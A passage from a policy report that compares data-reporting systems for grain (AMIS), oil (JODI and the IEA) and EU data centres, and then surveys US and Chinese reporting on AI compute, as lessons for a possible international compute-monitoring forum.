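AMIS costs very little. Up to January 2018, the organisations in the secretariat had contributed an estimated $5.5 million in kind, mostly staff time, and $1.6 million in cash. Governments had lent staff worth about $1 million, and just six countries had given money, a total of $1.7 million for projects. Together these contributions came to $9.8 million over about six and a half years, or $1.5 million a year, of which only about $500,000 was cash.

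Later support has also come in small voluntary contributions. AgroSpectrum Asia reports that Australia committed $250,000, which would have covered at most six months of cash spending at the earlier rate. A body funded this way can survive losing one donor more easily than losing the FAO's staff and offices.

The AMIS Information Group has kept meeting twice a year through a pandemic and a war between two members. It held its twelfth meeting in November 2017 and its thirtieth in Geneva on 23 and 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Agriculture group meeting weighs trends in global food market trade* (2026). The number of invited countries had risen to eight by 2024. Private traders, whom Brockhaus and Kalkuhl had found largely excluded, now have some role. Grain Trade Australia's *Ensuring clarity and consistency for Australian exporters in global grain markets* reports that the organisation's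 chief executive addressed the group on behalf of an international coalition of grain traders.

Officials also claim less for the system than some early supporters did. At the 2026 meeting, Boubaker Ben-Belhassen, who directs the FAO's markets and trade division, said that transparency could not prevent shocks but could reduce uncertainty and unnecessary reactions.

### Why members stayed

China, India and Saudi Arabia have stayed in AMIS, so these governments do not object to pooling data as such. They most likely treated the two bodies differently because of how other members use the figures. In the steel forum, a large figure counted against the member that reported it, whereas AMIS sets no targets that a country with large wheat stocks could breach.

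Members also share a fear of panic. Importing countries worry that exporters will cut them off, and exporting governments worry that a rush of foreign buyers will raise food prices at home. Early notice that supplies are adequate can help both. Steel officials had no comparable common interest, because a mill that closed in one country left more of the market to mills elsewhere.

China loses little by staying in the system because outsiders estimate its grain stocks anyway. If it stopped sending balances, the US Department of Agriculture would keep publishing figures for Chinese grain and traders would keep using them. By taking part, China can at least influence the figures. This cannot fully explain why it stays, because the OECD was also making independent estimates of Chinese steel capacity when China left the steel forum. That forum's mandate was also expiring, which gave dissatisfied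 members a convenient time to leave.

Critics can fairly say that AMIS has lasted because it requires so little of its members. A government that submits poor data or skips an emergency meeting faces almost no consequences. When ministers adopted the plan that created AMIS, De Schutter (2011), then the UN's special rapporteur on the right to food, complained that it addressed the symptoms of volatile prices rather than the causes, and that it was particularly weak on biofuels, which compete with food for crops. A body that tackled biofuel policy would have had to criticise some of its own members and might have lost them.

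The objection is serious if the aim is to change policy or enforce a limit, but much less so if the aim is to publish usable market figures. Members make some effort for AMIS, as the EU's monthly balances show, but they withhold what they consider sensitive, and staff have to correct or estimate the rest.

A compute forum that copied this model could probably attract more governments than one that accused its members of overbuilding, but the information they withheld would matter more than it does for grain. AMIS gets good figures for harvests, which governments want the market to know. Its figures for state reserves, which have the most strategic value, are much worse, and some governments already think of their AI chips the way they think of those reserves.

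## Oil statistics: the Joint Organisations Data Initiative and the International Energy Agency

Oil prices swung sharply in the late 1990s, and energy ministers partly blamed poor statistics, as agriculture ministers did with grain a decade later. Governments now report oil figures through two overlapping systems. The Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI) collects a short monthly form from any country willing to fill it in, and publishes the results for free. The International Energy Agency (IEA) collects a much longer form from its members, who must report under a treaty that also entitles them to one another's help in an oil shortage. The IEA also estimates the electricity use of data centres.

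### One form for producers and consumers

At a meeting of the International Energy Forum (IEF) in Riyadh in 2000, ministers from oil-exporting and oil-importing countries called for better data. Six organisations responded: the IEA, whose members mostly import oil; OPEC, the exporters' group; Eurostat, the EU's statistical office; the UN Statistics Division; and the regional bodies APEC, for the Asia-Pacific, and OLADE, for Latin America. Their joint declaration, the IEA's *Energy Data -- Gathering Organisations Announce Further Steps to Transparency*, said that observers had partly blamed opaque statistics for the volatile market. The organisations did not fully accept this criticism, which they qualified with "whether justified or not", but they agreed to a six-month trial in 2001.

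According to JODI's *History*, 55 countries joined the trial within six months and more than 70 within a year, covering 90 per cent of world oil supply and demand. The first form had only 42 figures, and each country sent it to an organisation it already belonged to. Ministers made the exercise permanent after meeting in Osaka in 2002, and the IEF's secretariat has co-ordinated it since January 2005.

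Ministers later wanted natural gas and production capacity added. A London energy meeting in December 2008 stressed the importance of reporting "upstream and downstream capacities and expansion plans", according to the IEF's *JODI Brochure*. The gas database opened to the public in 2014. Capacity was to have its own annual return, but JODI's public grades and monthly oil reviews still cover only flows and stocks. A ministry can look up last month's output, but expansion plans are company forecasts and often secret.

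### What goes into the form

The form has one half for crude oil and similar liquids and another for refined products such as petrol, diesel, jet fuel and fuel oil. The rows for crude, as OPEC sets them out, form a balance:

refinery intake = production + other sources + imports − exports + transfers − direct use − stock change − statistical difference

The statistical difference is the gap between the refinery intake a country reports and the intake implied by its other figures. Suppose a country reports production of 100 units, imports of 20, exports of 70 and a rise in stocks of 2. Its refineries should have received 48 units, so if they report 42, the difference is 6, or 14 per cent of reported intake. In ESCWA's training sheet, *JODI Oil Exercises*, the form flags any difference above 10 per cent and prompts the official to investigate. The check cannot catch errors that cancel out.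 If an exporter left 10 units out of both production and exports, the difference would not change.

Countries submit the form by the 25th of each month, in barrels, tonnes or litres. By 25 May, for example, a country sends its first figures for April and fuller ones for March. JODI treats national authorities' figures as authoritative, and its partner organisations can ask for an explanation but do not alter the data. Staff at the grain system, by contrast, rework members' balances.

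### Public grades without penalties

Twice a year, JODI publicly grades each country on three measures, and a bad grade has no consequence beyond being public. For "sustainability", which means regularity, a country earns a good grade by sending all six monthly forms. For timeliness, all six must arrive within two months of the month they describe, or within 40 days for IEA and OECD countries. For completeness, the country must supply more than 90 per cent of the figures for production, demand and stock changes.

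These grades measure effort, so a country could get full marks for wrong figures. A separate assessment compares JODI data with other monthly and annual sources or, where there are none, checks that the data are consistent with one another. Blue shading marks reasonable agreement, yellow refers users to the explanatory notes, and white means nobody has assessed the figure. For IEA and OECD countries, the assessment is a weak test of accuracy because it compares a government's first estimate for a month with its later return for the same month.

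In the second half of 2025, according to JODI, 61 of 118 economies earned a good grade for regularity, 46 for timeliness and 52 for completeness. Four consecutive assessments show little sustained improvement. The number with a good grade for regularity went from 61 in early 2024 to 72, then 66, then back to 61.

Eighteen economies sent no data in 2025, including Iran, Qatar, Oman, Angola and the United Arab Emirates. Six of the eighteen belonged to OPEC, one of the founding organisations, which then had twelve members. China, Russia, Brazil and Iraq did not earn a good grade on any measure.

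The table divides the same economies by whether they have another duty to report monthly oil data.

| Group | Economies | Good on all three measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA members | 32 | 25 | 78% |
| EU members outside the IEA | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| All others | 80 | 10 | about 13% |

Some of the gap reflects money and staff, since IEA members are mostly rich countries with large statistical offices, and JODI cites scarce resources as a problem. But wealth doesn't explain all of it, because Qatar and the Emirates are rich and sent no data, while India and Eswatini earned good grades on all three measures. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee good data either. Mexico belongs to the IEA and did not earn a good grade on any measure.

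As with the chipmakers' pooled capacity statistics, publishing the data for free weakens the incentive to report. A government that sends JODI nothing can still download everyone else's figures, so it loses only a good grade and some influence over how others see its market.

### Reporting in exchange for protection

The IEA's founding treaty, the 1974 *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (amended text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's law portal), followed the oil shock of the early 1970s. It requires each member to hold reserves equal to 90 days of its net oil imports and gives members a right to receive oil. Members must also regularly report data on their oil consumption, supply and reserves, and make the oil companies on their territory provide the information needed for those reports.

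The treaty also protects companies by requiring the agency to keep the information confidential. The agency's general reporting on oil companies excludes individual sales and customer lists, which are similar to the details that chipmakers refused to give Washington in 2021. A government cannot use this reporting to get information about a company on its territory that its own laws would not let it obtain.

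In return, a member that loses oil supplies gets help from the others. It absorbs a loss of up to 7 per cent of its normal consumption, and the other members share the obligation to cover the rest. For example, if a country imports all of the 1 million barrels it uses each day and loses 200,000 of them, it absorbs 70,000 and can claim 130,000 from the others.

Linking the benefit to the obligation also discourages some false reporting. If the same country had overstated its imports and consumption by 100,000 barrels a day, its claim in the crisis would rise to 223,000 barrels, but it would have had to keep its reserves about 9 million barrels larger until then. A country that understated its imports could keep smaller reserves, but would have a smaller claim in an emergency.

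The monthly return is far more detailed than JODI's form, especially on stocks. JODI's form has one line for closing stocks, while the IEA's *Monthly Oil Statistics (MOS) questionnaire* (2026) lists separately the oil held by governments, by special stockholding bodies and by companies with a legal duty to hold it. The questionnaire also covers oil stored abroad and "tickets", which are paid options to buy another company's oil in a crisis. It leaves out military stocks.

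When one country holds oil stocks in another, both countries report them. The country holding the stocks lists them by location, and the host country lists them by owner. If Belgium reports a million barrels in the Netherlands under an official agreement, the Netherlands should report a million barrels held for Belgium. A compute forum could use the same method for foreign-owned data centres by asking both the host government and the owner's government about each site.

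A standing group of representatives from member governments then continually assesses whether each country's measures are sufficient, and the governing board can make recommendations by majority vote. No single member can block an ordinary decision, because the others can reach the 60 per cent threshold even without the United States, which has the most votes (45 of the 190 in the amended treaty). In the steel forum, by contrast, China's refusal alone was enough to end the mandate.

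Every month the IEA publishes each member country's oil stocks in days of net imports. In March 2026 Japan had 200 days and Korea 208, while Australia, with 49, was the only member well below the minimum, according to IntelliNews' *How long would countries' oil stocks last?*. The board's recommendations are not binding, and Australia remains a member. So even in the IEA, the pressure on a country that falls short is mainly public embarrassment.

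The benefit limits who can take part. IEA's *Membership* explains that a candidate must belong to the OECD, hold the 90 days of reserves and have laws that make oil companies report on request. China and Russia are not OECD members, so they do not qualify. None of the six countries that want to join earned three good grades from JODI in late 2025. If Brazil joins and its reporting then improves, that would be better evidence that membership raises data quality than a comparison between rich members and poorer outsiders.

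### How good are the stock figures?

An accurate count of barrels can still mislead if some of the oil is unusable. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1989), an audit for the US Congress, found that most members technically met the 90-day rule, but many did not have 90 days of accessible emergency stocks. Three of the 18 net importers did not meet the rule even technically.

The current IEA method makes some allowance for this. The agency deducts 10 per cent from stocks for unusable oil, such as the layer at the bottom of a tank. It also deducts 4 per cent from both crude stocks and crude imports for naphtha, a raw material for the chemical industry. A country importing 1 million barrels of crude a day therefore needs 100 million barrels in its tanks to reach 90 days, since 100 × 0.96 × 0.9 ÷ 0.96 = 90.

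Oil stocks in countries outside the IEA are much harder to establish. China sends JODI monthly figures on demand and imports, but it does not publish a regular total for its crude reserves. Analysts infer the change in stocks from the other flows, so errors build up as they do for grain. If a country's refineries use 15 million barrels a day, a 1 per cent error in that figure adds up to about 55 million barrels in a year. That is more than the fall in China's stocks in June 2026, which the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) estimated at 41 million barrels.

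Satellite images offer a check that does not depend on a government's figures. Many crude tanks have a roof that floats on the oil and sinks as the tank empties. The wall casts one shadow on the ground outside and another on the roof inside, and for a given position of the sun both are proportional to the height of wall above the surface they fall on. The share of the tank that is full is therefore roughly

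1 − (length of inner shadow ÷ length of outer shadow).

If the inner shadow is 12 metres long and the outer one is 30 metres, the tank is about 60 per cent full. The method does not work for tanks with fixed roofs or for underground storage, such as the salt caverns that hold the US strategic reserve. It also could not count chips, because the outside of a data centre does not change when an operator fills its racks.

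Analysts can still disagree about where the oil market is heading when they have better stock data. In November 2026, JPMorgan judged that the market had returned to surplus in September, while the IEA was forecasting continued deficits (Xu, *JPMorgan sees global oil market return to surplus*, 2026).

### War and American withdrawals in 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026, with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, tested both systems. Tanker traffic almost stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried around 20 million barrels a day. JODI's figures came too late to guide the first response, because even the earliest returns for March were not due until late April. By July, 47 countries had updated their figures to May, according to the IEF's *Monthly Oil & Gas Data Review* (2026). To avoid false jumps when a country stops reporting, the IEF calculates its totals only from countries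 that have reported every month since January 2020.

IEA members agreed on 11 March to make 400 million barrels available, the largest of the six joint actions in the agency's history. Soon afterwards the IEA (2026) published a list of national contributions totalling 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. It could not yet divide seven countries' contributions between public and industry stocks. Members had released 252 million barrels by 12 June, according to *Oil stocks of OECD countries fall to lowest level since 1990* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The release gave members a concrete benefit from decades of holding and reporting stocks, of a kind JODI cannot offer.

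In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IEF and the UN department that contains the Statistics Division (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). JODI still included American figures after the order, and the IEF's September review, *JODI Oil Update* (2026), covered US production and demand for July. Countries report through any partner organisation they belong to, and the United States still belonged to the IEA and APEC.

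In September the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, threatened to withdraw the United States from the IEA as well unless the agency changed course, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). Wright objected to the agency's attention to climate change and its energy scenarios, and wanted it to concentrate on its core mission. The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's funding. As with the steel forum, which broke up, a policy dispute put a data system at risk. A compute forum could reduce that risk by collecting data through several existing organisations, as JODI does, but this would help only while the departing government still gathered the figures at home.

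## The European Union's compulsory reporting by data centres

The IEA's treaty requires governments to report on oil, whereas the European Union requires the companies that run data centres to report on them. Since 2024, operators of all but the smallest sites have had to send a yearly return to a database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU wants to know how much electricity and water the sites use, but operators must also report how much computing equipment each site has installed.

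### Who reports, and who sees the returns

The reporting duty comes from a 2023 law, the recast Energy Efficiency Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. They apply to every data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand, which is the sum of the power ratings of its servers, storage and network equipment. That is enough to run roughly 345 H100 chips at about 1.45 kW each.

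The first reports were due by 15 September 2024 and covered 2023. Later ones are due each 15 May and cover the previous calendar year. Operators file separately for each location, through a national scheme if their country has one and otherwise directly to the Commission. They give the site's owner, operator, municipality and opening date, and supply 24 indicators. Most of these concern energy, water, waste heat and renewable power, and the rest cover floor area, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. Operators must keep records of their meters and measurement points for ten years, but the regulation gives nobody a right to inspect a site.

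The Commission can see every data centre's report, and each government can see those from its own territory. The public sees only national and EU totals for the number of sites, IT power, energy and water, along with average efficiency ratios. The regulation withholds averages for a type or size of data centre when fewer than three sites contribute, but it sets no such minimum for national totals. In the first round, only one site reported from each of Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta, so each country's published figures were those of a single site. Croatia's site had 0.88 MW of computing equipment and used 7.71 GWh of energy.

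### The first round

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, found that 770 sites had reported by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline. It estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres, so about 35 per cent had reported. The table shows the seven countries with the most sites.

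| Country | Estimated sites | Sites reporting | Share | Reported IT power, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 947 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 1,311 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 103 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 92 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 101 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 316 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 114 |
| All 27 members | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 3,739 |

The 35 per cent is not really a compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 includes sites too small to have to report, and only 608 of the 770 returns came from sites that declared more than 500 kW. No government could supply a full count of the data centres on its territory, and the EU has no register of operators, so the Commission did not know which operators to contact about missing returns.

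Cyprus, Czechia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia supplied no data, and Estonia sent only ranges for three sites. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, found that at the end of January 2025 three countries had not appointed the representative without whom operators could not report, and 21 had not passed the necessary national legislation. The Green Web Foundation, in *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*, knew of no consequences for failing to report. Germany, which had its own law with a lower threshold of 300 kW, had the best coverage of any member state.

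Many operators also lacked the data. More than half of the reporting sites were colocation centres, whose tenants own the servers and often have contracts that keep information about them confidential. In a workshop poll of 71 people, three-quarters rated the reporting process difficult or fairly difficult.

Coverage was probably lower still when measured by electricity. The national totals add up to about 14 terawatt-hours for 2023. The European Commission's *Data centres energy hungry challenge* (2025) cites an IEA estimate of 70 terawatt-hours for 2024, so the returns captured roughly a fifth of consumption. Growth between the two years and small sites explain part of the gap, but some very large sites must also be missing.

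### How far to trust the returns

The Commission's software did not check entries automatically, so the researchers tested them afterwards. One test divides a site's yearly energy use by its installed power, which gives the number of hours the equipment would have run at full load. The results were implausible for 183 sites, typically below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. The assessment rates 76.8 per cent of sites as reliable, which its conclusion rounds up to about 80. That is probably too high, because it counts only 151 sites as having unreliable data, although 183 failed this one test.

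Some published figures also conflict. The assessment puts average IT power at 17 MW per site, but dividing the national totals by the number of sites that declared their power gives about 5 MW. The median is 1.3 MW. A few entries in the wrong unit could have raised the average to 17 MW, and the researchers may have left such entries out of the national totals.

France's total looks doubtful too. Its sites declared more computing power than Germany's but used only about half as much energy. Even if all of that energy had gone to the computers, they would have drawn only 21 per cent of their rated power on average.

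Simon Hinterholzer, who co-wrote the assessment, was less positive than its conclusion. According to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, he said that no clear picture of energy consumption had emerged because data were often missing or poor. He also pointed to sites that reported higher energy use for their computers than for the whole building, though fewer than one per cent of returns contained that error.

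In the second round of reporting, for 2024, the Netherlands published data for 104 sites, 24 more than a year earlier, according to *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) by the Uptime Institute, a company that researches and certifies data centres. But 27 per cent of those sites left out their total energy use, their computing energy use, or both. These sites held 48 per cent of the floor space, so they were on average about two and a half times as large as the others.

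### The dispute over secrecy

The directive requires operators to publish information about their own sites, except for trade secrets. When the Commission drafted the detailed rules in December 2023, it planned to publish its database only in aggregated form. Microsoft and the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted stronger protection for the reported data. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) revealed that each proposed the same new article and that the Commission added it almost word for word. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) had also recommended erasing the data.

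An EU official told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal. That is true of publication, but the new article also classes every figure for an individual site as commercially confidential under the EU's rules on access to documents and environmental information, which gives officials grounds to refuse public requests. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities of their duty to keep these figures confidential.

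Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, including the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law in Amsterdam, argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Researchers also want the figures. Alex de Vries-Gao, who estimates AI's environmental footprint, said so little was public that he had to work mostly from aggregates. Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, reported that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause, which they called unlawful.

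Microsoft said it supported greater transparency as long as confidential business information stayed protected. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published their figures. Even with the figures kept secret, only about a third of sites reported. Critics can point to this low compliance, but it does not show how many sites would have reported if the figures had been public.

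According to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), the Netherlands published its data more transparently than any other member state, but worries about confidentiality compromised the second round of reporting. More Dutch sites reported that year, but many of the larger ones left out their energy use. Publishing the data openly may have caused some of these omissions, although more than a third of Dutch sites had already left out their installed power in the first round.

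If Irion's approach prevailed, water use would be easier to release than computing power. A competitor can learn little from a site's water consumption, but can use its IT power and energy use together to work out how much equipment a company has and how heavily it runs it. The campaigners could therefore win access to most environmental data while the figures that matter most for tracking AI compute stayed confidential.

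### What the returns reveal about AI

IT power is the most useful of the 24 indicators for tracking AI computing capacity, but if installed power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. A site that had 100 MW until the end of June and 500 MW afterwards would report 300 MW for the year, in a return due the following May. Operators that cannot determine their installed power may instead report the maximum load the building can support, so the published totals can include capacity for equipment that has not been installed.

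Energy use gives a rough measure of utilisation:

average load = computing energy in a year ÷ (installed IT power × 8,760 hours)

A site whose 100 MW of computing equipment used 613 GWh in a year would have run at 70 per cent of its rated load on average. That figure measures electricity use rather than calculations, and a chip still draws power while it waits for data.

The return does have an indicator for server capacity, but it suits ordinary servers. Operators add up each server's score on SERT, an industry benchmark, and may estimate the score from tables that list central processors by part number. An operator that used such a table for a server with eight AI chips would count only its central processors. The Commission's assessment concedes that the indicator may have been too vague to capture servers built around graphics chips, the type most used for AI. Operators must include only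 servers installed since the regulation took effect, and the Commission does not publish the totals.

The form does not cover the type or number of AI chips, how they are connected, whether anyone uses them to train models, or planned expansion. It also does not identify the tenants of colocation centres, who may include AI developers.

The EU returns don't include chip data, so their total of 3,739 MW is consistent with a wide range of estimates of AI compute. If all of it powered H100s, there would be about 2.6 million of them. If it all powered GB200s, they would be equivalent to about 4.5 million H100s, and if it all powered ordinary servers, there would be no AI compute.

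The reported figures can still improve other people's estimates. A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by its computing energy use, and it measures overhead such as cooling. Among sites above 10 MW, the average PUE in the first round of reporting was 1.14 in Ireland, 1.32 in Germany and 1.33 in France. These are yearly averages rather than peaks, but analysts can compare them with the overhead factors they assume, such as Epoch AI's 1.2 and 1.4.

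### The 2026 rating scheme

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a scheme that uses some of this data to give data centres a public label. The label grades energy and water efficiency from A to G, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a draft from March, put sites with a PUE of up to 1.15 in energy class A and those between 1.25 and 1.35 in class C. By those thresholds, the average large Irish site would have received an A and the average large German site a C.

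The label also covers the reuse of waste heat, clean electricity generated on site and flexible use of the grid. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, had two months to scrutinise the rules before they took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and plans a review by the end of 2028.

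The labels will give the public some information about individual sites for the first time across the EU, but little about computing. The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the March draft for leaving out the efficiency of the IT equipment. A site could have a good PUE while its servers did almost no useful work, because PUE counts all the electricity that reaches them as productive.

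The Commission is also considering minimum performance standards. Its consultation closes on 14 December 2026, and it plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026). DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) opposes such standards at this stage, arguing that several rounds of reporting have not yet produced a robust baseline. The objection is reasonable given the quality of the first returns, but accepting it would allow operators' poor reporting to delay the rules that would bind them.

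### What a voluntary forum could expect

Even with a legal duty to report, the EU had no reliable national figure for most of its members in the first year. A global forum would have no such duty, and many of its members would have no list of their data centres. It would depend on national reporting laws, as the IEA does. Germany's results suggest that such laws help, but this is weak evidence because Germany is only one country and its industry is unusually large.

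A forum interested only in large AI sites would have fewer sites to cover than the EU scheme, which includes hundreds of modest server halls that hardly matter for advanced AI. Only 55 of the sites that reported in the first round declared more than 10 MW, enough for about 6,900 H100s. The 320,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10^27 FLOP training run would need some 460 MW. The forum could therefore set a much higher threshold and check each return individually. Its results would then depend on a few dozen operators, however, and the Dutch figures suggest that larger sites are more likely to leave out the important numbers.

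European governments could bring little site-level data to such a forum under the present rules. The confidentiality clause binds both the Commission and national authorities, and member states cannot see one another's returns in the database. Steel forum members, including China, gave most of the other governments access to figures for each plant, which is more than EU members yet share with one another about data centres.

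## What the United States and China report about their own compute

The European Union hosted less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so even a perfect European database would cover only a small part of the buildout. Most of the rest is in the United States and China. The American government publishes no total for the country's AI compute. Chinese officials announce one several times a year, but two agencies give different figures, and outsiders can easily misread the unit.

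### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

In July 2026, a panel of 40 experts, which the UN General Assembly had set up the year before, published its first report on AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts 75 per cent of the computing power of the "500 largest-known" AI clusters in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere. The report's executive summary omits "known" and refers to the "top 500 AI supercomputers", wording that UN News (2026) repeated. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) made a broader claim, that two countries hold "roughly 90%" of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems.

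The panel took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which draws on company announcements, supercomputer rankings and existing lists to identify systems that could train large AI models. A system had to be on one campus, use AI chips, and reach at least 1 per cent of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time it opened. In March 2025 the fastest was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips owned by the AI developer xAI, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s to qualify. The threshold was lower for older systems, so the list is not a ranking of the 500 largest. The country shares are calculated from the advertised peak 16-bit speed of 470 systems.

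Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They consider the distribution broadly representative, and the national shares depend heavily on that judgement. If the known systems are 15 per cent of the total, and China has a quarter of the unknown capacity rather than 15 per cent of it, its share of the world total would be about 23 per cent. The search also found few of Google's own chips, because the company uses them internally and publishes little about where they are. This is one of the biggest gaps in the data, since Google is the largest owner of AI compute, with about a quarter of the world's total according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

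The data stop in March 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute probably more than tripled between then and the panel's report. The shares also describe where machines are located rather than who uses them, since customers elsewhere can rent many of them through cloud services. The Next Web's statement that the United States "controls" three-quarters of the compute therefore goes further than the evidence.

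Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the same American share as the UN panel, but they link to the same dataset, which Epoch AI now maintains, so their figure does not independently confirm the panel's. A report to a forum by the United States or China would be new evidence, provided the government had collected the data from operators.

### The reporting rule that never took effect

The United States came close to collecting such data. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require companies to report large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

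Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary, describes two triggers for reporting to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, one based on compute use and the other on capacity. A company would have to report if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if it had a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, with chips linked by a network running at 300 gigabits a second or faster. Companies would report their plans for the next six months every quarter, and the bureau would then send follow-up questions.

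Chips that train one model together constantly exchange results, so a fast network distinguishes a training cluster from a hall of loosely connected servers. The executive order had set the threshold for network speed at 100 gigabits a second (Mayer Brown, 2024), and the bureau's higher figure would have exempted clusters with older or cheaper networks.

The speed threshold was more open to interpretation. Akin Gump describes it in "computational operations" per second without giving a number format. Reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s with 8-bit numbers, or about 101,000 with 16-bit numbers. Even Colossus was only twice the threshold in 16-bit terms, so the rule would at first have covered a handful of sites, then more each year as chips became faster.

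President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The draft rule would have amended regulations, issued under the Defense Production Act, for surveys of the defence industrial base. The government therefore kept its legal power to ask for the data but no longer had an instruction to do so.

### Counting electricity instead

Since then, most federal effort has gone into measuring how much power data centres use. The US Energy Department's statistical agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA, unrelated to the International Energy Agency, or IEA), has no measured national figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate of 176 terawatt-hours for 2023, about 4.4 per cent of American electricity use.

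In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies operating data centres in those areas and asked each to report on at least one site, including its energy sources, electricity use, cooling and servers. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had called for a compulsory annual survey, but the EIA confirmed in a letter to Warren that answers to the pilots were voluntary. Warren's office (2026) objected that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centres, and published the agency's reply that it planned a mandatory survey.

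The agency proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data centre whose computing equipment is designed to draw at least 1 MW, enough for about 690 H100s. The agency expects 1,400 returns a year, each taking a little under nine hours. It plans to start in 2027 with data for the previous year and is taking comments until 26 January. In the notice, the agency does not state whether companies would have to answer, despite its promise to Warren, and it does not list the questions. The pilots included questions about servers, so the survey may include one about AI chips.

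The agency would publish only totals, because a 2018 law protects statistical returns and restricts their use to statistical purposes. It therefore could not give a foreign forum a list of sites. The forum would receive a national figure for electricity, with the same ambiguity as Europe's power totals. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress require a compulsory return that separates training from other AI work. Operators could find that hard to fill in, because the same chips can switch between the two from one week to the next.

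SunMedia's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that Congress instead passed an affordability and jobs bill on 1 December that tells the agency to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing return filed by electric utilities. Because utilities file the form, a data centre operator could not avoid being counted by ignoring a questionnaire. The article also reports that federal regulators have approved a rule requiring utilities to enter customers drawing 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, including in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States.

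A register like this could solve the problem that held back the European scheme, whose officials did not know which operators had to report. A 50 MW site could hold up to about 34,000 H100s, so the register should include most of the sites where a company could train a very large model. However, it could miss sites that generate their own power, and it would record only electrical load.

Grid officials also want to know which projects are real. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same data centre, which inflates forecasts. The Energy Department told regulators in October that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or fall through would help charge the right customers for new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). States are also responding to speculative projects. *Efforts to curb data center speculation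 gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs for large customers among the measures taking shape. A 2025 Texas law requires customers seeking 75 MW or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. A forum could use such disclosures to judge how much announced capacity to discount, but they go to utilities and regulators.

### China's official totals

China reports computing speed directly. On 20 October 2026 Xie Cun, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), said that the country had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of September, 146 per cent more than a year earlier (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, Xinhua). One EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,000 PFLOPS, the unit some Chinese agencies use.

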